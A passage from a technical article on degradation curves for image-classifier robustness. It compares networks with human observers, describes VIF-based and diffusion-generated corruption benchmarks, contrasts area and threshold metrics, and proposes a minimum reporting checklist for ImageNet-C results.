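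Other early curves compared networks with people. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed participants each image for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of 16 categories. The noise experiment had eight strengths, and the table gives accuracy at two of them. The noise width is the most that the noise can add to or subtract from a pixel.

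| Observer | No noise (%) | Noise width 0.1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 |

VGG-16 starts 9 points above the human average and ends 31 points below it, so the two curves cross at quite mild noise. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme et al., 2018) extended the experiments to twelve manipulations, most at seven or eight strengths, and 82,880 human trials. People and networks did about equally well on minor colour changes, but people were more robust to all the other manipulations.

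### Building a curve

The horizontal axis can show a parameter of the corruption, a severity label or a measured change in the image. Parameter values, such as the standard deviation of the noise, are the easiest to reproduce and allow comparisons between studies that chose different levels. Severity labels allow comparisons with published ImageNet-C results, although the levels they denote are unevenly spaced and sometimes out of order. A measured change puts several corruptions on a common scale, but that scale depends on the measure.

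The sampled corruption strengths should cover the range where accuracy falls, which a pilot run can locate. Dodge and Karam found little loss in accuracy between JPEG qualities 100 and 20, so they put all their samples between 20 and 2. In a later comparison with people, *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they doubled the maximum noise because participants in preliminary tests still did well at the old maximum.

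Every curve should also include accuracy on clean images, because images at zero corruption strength may already have been altered. In the 2017 human comparison, AlexNet's accuracy was about 84% on full-contrast images but 70% at zero noise. The 2018 paper mentions that its noise images were first turned grey and reduced to 30% contrast, which probably explains the gap in the earlier experiment too. A curve that starts at 70% would not show the accuracy lost to this preparation.

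Error bars are useful only if the caption defines them, because an overlap between bars means something different depending on whether they show a standard error, a standard deviation or a full range. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 images at 50% accuracy. This covers the choice of images but not differences between training runs. Geirhos and colleagues drew the full range over seven sets of images for each network and the full range over participants for humans, which makes the bars much wider. Dodge and Karam's 2017 bars show one standard deviation.

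Each corruption should have its own curve, because a combined curve would not show how each one affects accuracy. *AQuA* (2021), a paper on assessing image quality for video analytics, reports that slight motion or defocus blur lowers classifiers' accuracy almost linearly, whereas a modest change in brightness has little effect.

### Visually-continuous corruption robustness

The same parameter value can affect two photographs differently. The same increase in brightness may make the object in a dark photograph easier to see but wash out the object in a pale one. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore places each corrupted image on the axis by how much it has changed visually.

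Their measure uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the original image $x$ is still available in the corrupted image $x'$. VIF is 1 for identical images and can exceed 1 if the change improves the image. The visual change is

$$\Delta_v(x,x')=\max\big(0,\,1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x')\big)$$

It runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for a complete loss of visual information. Shen and colleagues then build a curve for each corruption in four steps:

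1. They pick a random photograph and a random parameter value from the corruption's full range, apply the corruption and measure the visual change. They repeat this until they have 50,000 images.
2. They sort the images into 40 bins by visual change and calculate the model's accuracy in each bin that contains enough images.
3. They fit a monotonic spline to these accuracies. This is a smooth curve that can't rise as the visual change increases, and it starts at the model's clean accuracy.
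4. They calculate the area under the spline.

The area estimates the model's expected accuracy when every degree of visual change is equally likely:

$$\mathcal{R}_a=\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\big[P(f(x')\text{ is correct}\mid\Delta_v=v)\big]$$

A second version replaces accuracy with consistency, the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after corruption. An operator can also measure consistency on unlabelled images.

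Shen and colleagues checked how much of the visual range ImageNet-C covers for the nine corruptions that both test sets include. They count a bin as covered if it holds at least 20 images.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C coverage (%) | Shen and colleagues' coverage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 | 97.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 | 92.3 |
| Shot noise | 46.2 | 59.0 |
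| Frost | 43.6 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 | 87.2 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 | 64.1 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 | 94.9 |

Coverage is low for shot and impulse noise because evenly spaced parameter values produce few images with a small visual change. For those small changes, the curve is interpolated from the clean accuracy.

ImageNet-C has almost no images with Gaussian noise below a visual change of 0.5, which affects how models rank. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images, is more accurate on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise than SIN_IN_IN, whose training also included the original photographs, but SIN has a smaller area under the curve. Two networks trained with NoisyMix are almost tied on ImageNet-C, but one has a larger area under the curve than the other. Shen and colleagues describe ImageNet-C as biased towards strong noise. That is fair if every degree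 of visual change should count equally, but equal weighting along the VIF axis is also a convention. Shen and colleagues suggest other weights for particular uses, such as more weight on heavy snow for a system in the Arctic.

VIF also limits the method to blur, noise and other changes to pixel values, so the method does not suit geometric changes such as elastic transformation.

### Comparing a network's curve with the human curve

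Shen and colleagues collected human answers online for 14 corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C. The 7,718 participants who passed the qualification and attention checks gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. As in the earlier experiments, participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories.

Two indices compare the human curve $s^h$ with a model's curve $s^m$. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) is the share of the area under the human curve that the model matches. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is the share of the model's own area that lies above the human curve. With $(z)^+=\max(0,z)$,

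$$\mathrm{HMRI}=1-\frac{\int_0^1\big(s^h(v)-s^m(v)\big)^+dv}{\int_0^1 s^h(v)\,dv},\qquad \mathrm{MRSI}=\frac{\int_0^1\big(s^m(v)-s^h(v)\big)^+dv}{\int_0^1 s^m(v)\,dv}$$

Suppose the area under the human curve is 0.80 and the area under the model's curve is 0.70. The human curve is higher over part of the range, where the area between the curves is 0.12. The model's curve is higher over the rest, where the area between them is 0.02. HMRI is then 1 − 0.12/0.80 = 0.85, and MRSI is 0.02/0.70, or about 0.03. In a single ratio of the total areas, 0.70/0.80 = 0.875, the model's lead at some corruption strengths would cancel part of its deficit at others.

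On Gaussian noise, no network reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, although the best three exceeded human accuracy once the visual change passed about 0.85, where people can barely recognise anything. On uniform noise, the two indices rank two vision transformers differently. The larger, DeiT-B, has the higher HMRI, but its accuracy falls sharply beyond a visual change of 0.8, and the smaller DeiT-S has the higher MRSI.

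The gap between networks and people is widest for blur. On glass blur, an ordinary ResNet-50 has an area of 0.468, while the human area is about 0.82, calculated from the network's rounded published indices. Fine-tuning the network on newly generated images raised its area to 0.647. Shen and colleagues conclude that networks are further behind people than earlier work had found. Their data show a large gap, but they also recruited different participants, so the wider range of corruption they tested may not explain all of the difference from earlier results.

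People responded to Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise in nearly the same way, and the 83% confidence bands around the four curves overlapped. (For two independent estimates with equal standard errors, non-overlapping 83% intervals roughly correspond to a significant difference at the 5% level.) Networks did better on strong uniform noise than on strong Gaussian noise. One curve could therefore describe human performance on all four noise types, but a network needs a separate curve for each.

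### Continuous shifts from a diffusion model

Simple image algorithms can't produce convincing changes such as gradually deepening snow. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) generates series of images with such changes using Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The same questions about curves apply to this benchmark, although its images are generated, whereas ImageNet-C corrupts existing photographs.

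For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, Dünkel and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, that pushes the generated image from "class" towards "class in snow", for example. The adapter's weights are multiplied by a scale $s$ before they are added to the model's own:

$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$$

Raising the scale $s$ while keeping the random seed fixed produces similar scenes with increasing snow. Dünkel and colleagues leave the adapter off for the first quarter of the generation steps, when the model determines the layout of the image. The published test set has 32,028 images at each of six scales from 0 to 2.5, covering eight styles, such as cartoon and painting, and six kinds of weather.

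A strong shift can destroy the object, which makes a classifier's error meaningless. A filter therefore compares each image with a text description and with the unshifted image. On a hand-labelled sample, it removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class and 12% of those that still did. The filter uses features from CLIP and DINOv2, and versions of both are among the tested models. It might remove images that are difficult for these models, so their scores could be a little too high.

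An image's failure point is the lowest scale at which a classifier $f$ no longer gives the correct class $c$:

$$s_{\text{fail}}=\min\{s: f(X(s))\neq c\}$$

The distribution of failure points over many images shows whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. Under snow, failures build up steadily as the scale rises, while under the cartoon style most occur around a scale of 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may start to label the cartoons as comic books, an ImageNet class. With six tested scales, each failure point is known only to the nearest half unit. Failure points also don't reflect recovery, since an image that the classifier gets wrong at 1.5 and right at 2 still has a failure point of 1.5.

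For some shifts, the ranking of models by accuracy drop depends on the shift's scale. Under the painting style, the standard vision transformer (ViT) loses less accuracy than the other architectures at low scales and more at high ones. Its clean accuracy is the lowest in that comparison, at 87%, which gives it an advantage in any measure of accuracy lost. Rankings also change across seven strengths of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, so the effect isn't limited to generated images.

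Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied if their one-sigma intervals overlap. This is a lenient test for a difference, because two independent estimates with equal standard errors can count as different when the gap between them is only 1.4 times the standard error of that gap. Some of the smaller rank changes could therefore be due to chance.

Absolute accuracies can cross as well. The table compares ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, with a large CLIP model, averaged over all 14 shifts.

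| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B accuracy (%) | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 accuracy (%) | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

ConvNeXt-B has the better mean corruption error (0.359 against 0.445 for CLIP, with AlexNet at 1), but CLIP has the better relative mean corruption error (0.228 against 0.686). The degradation curves show why the two metrics disagree. ConvNeXt-B is more accurate up to a scale of 1.5, the two models are level at 2, and CLIP is more accurate at 2.5.

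### Area, thresholds and crossing points

People choosing a model will still want one or two numbers from its curves. The area under an accuracy curve gives average performance over the chosen range, and a severity average is a coarse version of it. A threshold gives the corruption strength at which accuracy first falls below a requirement. The invented models below show how these two measures can lead to different choices.

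| Strength | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model G accuracy (%) | 80 | 74 | 68 | 62 | 56 | 50 | 65.0 |
| Model H accuracy (%) | 84 | 83 | 81 | 76 | 30 | 10 | 63.4 |

The areas come from joining the points with straight lines. G has the larger area, but if the application needs 75% accuracy, G drops below that at a corruption strength of about 0.17 and H only at about 0.60. If it needs 55%, G meets the requirement up to a strength of 0.83 and H up to 0.69. H tolerates stronger corruption for requirements above about 60%, and G does for lower ones down to 50%, where G's curve ends. Someone who sets the requirement after seeing the curves can therefore choose which model looks better.

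Comparing models by threshold gives the same ranking however the strength axis is stretched or compressed, while comparing them by area may not. If we replot the curves against the square root of strength, the areas become 69.5 for G and 72.2 for H, so H overtakes G. The models still fall below 75% in the same order, because rescaling the axis can't change which point comes first. That order may change if we replace the parameter value with a measured visual change, since this sorts the images into different groups.

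A simple competitor can also supply the threshold. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, test models that estimate a quantity from other sensors' readings, such as heart rate from a wristband. They add ten kinds of sensor fault at 20 severities, one sensor channel at a time, and compare the model with a naive predictor that always gives the average of the training data. The baseline crossing severity is the lowest severity at which any combination of fault $d$ and channel $c$ makes the model's error at least as large as the naive predictor's:

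$$s_{\text{cross}}=\min_{d,c}\,\min\{s:\mathrm{RMSE}_{d,c,s}\ge\mathrm{RMSE}_{\text{naive}}\}$$

RMSE is the root mean squared error. On the heart-rate data, the best of the nine models is different under each of three measures. The ratio in the table is corrupted error divided by clean error, so lower is better. The clean errors are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Clean error (beats per minute) | Mean corrupted error | Ratio | Crossing severity |
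| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernTCN | 2.4 | 5.27 | 2.19 | 0.45 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 7.4 | 9.65 | 1.31 | Never |
| PatchTSMixer | 9.3 | 10.25 | 1.10 | 0.05 |

ModernTCN has the lowest error under faults, even though faults more than double its error on average. PatchTSMixer degrades least, but at least one fault makes it no better than the naive predictor at the lowest tested severity. Its clean error is already high, so it probably had little margin over the naive predictor to begin with. Only xLSTM-Mixer stays ahead of the naive predictor throughout.

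Crossing severity is a useful warning but a weak basis for ranking models. It depends on the worst of many curves, so a dataset with more sensor channels has more chances of an early crossing. In 19 of the 81 combinations of model and dataset, the crossing came at 0.05, the lowest severity tested, so those results are tied. Across all nine datasets, the models did not differ statistically significantly in crossing severity ($p=0.187$), but they did in mean error and in the ratio. Brandt and colleagues recommend reading the three measures together.

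### Objections to curves

Degradation curves make models hard to rank. Ten models and 15 corruptions produce 150 curves, and the curves of most pairs of models will probably cross somewhere. Software can make the curves easier to explore. *VisMoDAI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool that plots an image-captioning model's performance under 16 corruptions at five severities, with the original images as severity 0. Users can move from a line chart to particular tasks, such as counting or naming colours, and to individual images. This helps them diagnose a model but doesn't rank models. A benchmark that needs a ranking should report a scalar, preferably the plain average corrupted error, next to the curves.

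Authors also choose which curves to print, and they may choose the flattering ones. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, tested four small networks on seven medical datasets with five corruptions, which makes 35 possible charts, and printed a "representative" selection. They say the selection isn't meant to show that their network performs best at every severity, and they give corruption averages for every dataset. But readers can't tell from the selected charts how typical they are. A full error table in an appendix or data file would let them check, and would take far less space than 35 charts.

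The compute needed for a curve depends mainly on how the images are spread over it. Running all 50,000 validation images through 15 corruptions at 20 strengths would take 15 million predictions, four times as many as ImageNet-C. Shen and colleagues spread 50,000 images over the whole axis, a fifth of what ImageNet-C uses for each corruption. Each bin then has about 1,250 images on average, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points at 50% accuracy. Generating images adds to the compute, and Dünkel and colleagues needed around 2,000 GPU hours to train their adapters. For the five existing ImageNet-C levels, publishing the curve takes no extra computation, because every researcher who reports an mCE has already computed the points.

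Curves still depend on the choice of strength axis, as the areas of G and H show, but they make that dependence visible. If a paper publishes the parameter values and the errors, readers can redraw the curve on another axis, which they can't do with an average.

A monotonic fit can erase real reversals. The AugMix-trained network's errors on elastic transformation are 31, 53, 37, 48 and 71% at levels 1 to 5. A least-squares fit constrained never to decrease replaces the second and third values with 45%, so the dip disappears. The mean stays at 48%, but the level at which error first exceeds 50% moves from 2 to 5.

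A test procedure can build in the same assumption before anyone fits a curve. Dodge and Karam (2017) showed the most distorted version of each image first. If the participant or network recognised it, they counted all the milder versions as correct without testing them. This saved time and kept participants from remembering a clearer version, but it also ruled out reversals and rewarded guessing. By our calculation, random, independent guesses among the ten dog breeds would score 10% at the strongest distortion and 41% at the mildest, because each milder version offers another chance and successes carry over. Smoothing is still reasonable when the points are noisy, if the plot also shows the measured values and their error bars.

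Dünkel and colleagues ask researchers to report accuracy at several shift scales instead of one combined metric. It seems better to report both, and to set any thresholds before testing, based on the application.

### A minimum report

For ImageNet-C, a report that lets others recompute the usual summaries can be quite short:

| Item | What to publish |
| --- | --- |
| Clean error | One value, measured with the same preprocessing as the corrupted images |
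| Average corrupted error | One value |
| Individual errors | 75 values, one for each corruption type and severity level |
| Baseline values | The baseline model's name, clean error and mean error on each of the 15 types |
| Pipeline | Released files or corruptions applied in memory, code version, resizing and cropping, any training on the test corruptions, any adaptation during testing |
| Uncertainty | Images per level, number of training runs, spread between runs, meaning of any error bars |

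The first four rows are enough to calculate mCE, relative mCE, the absolute drop, the retention ratio and the error on the worst corruption type. Effective robustness also requires the accuracies of the reference models.

The table of errors doesn't show whether two models fail on the same images, which matters when their scores are close. A file for each model recording only whether each prediction was right would let readers check this. At one bit per image, each file would take less than half a megabyte before compression for all 3.75 million ImageNet-C images.
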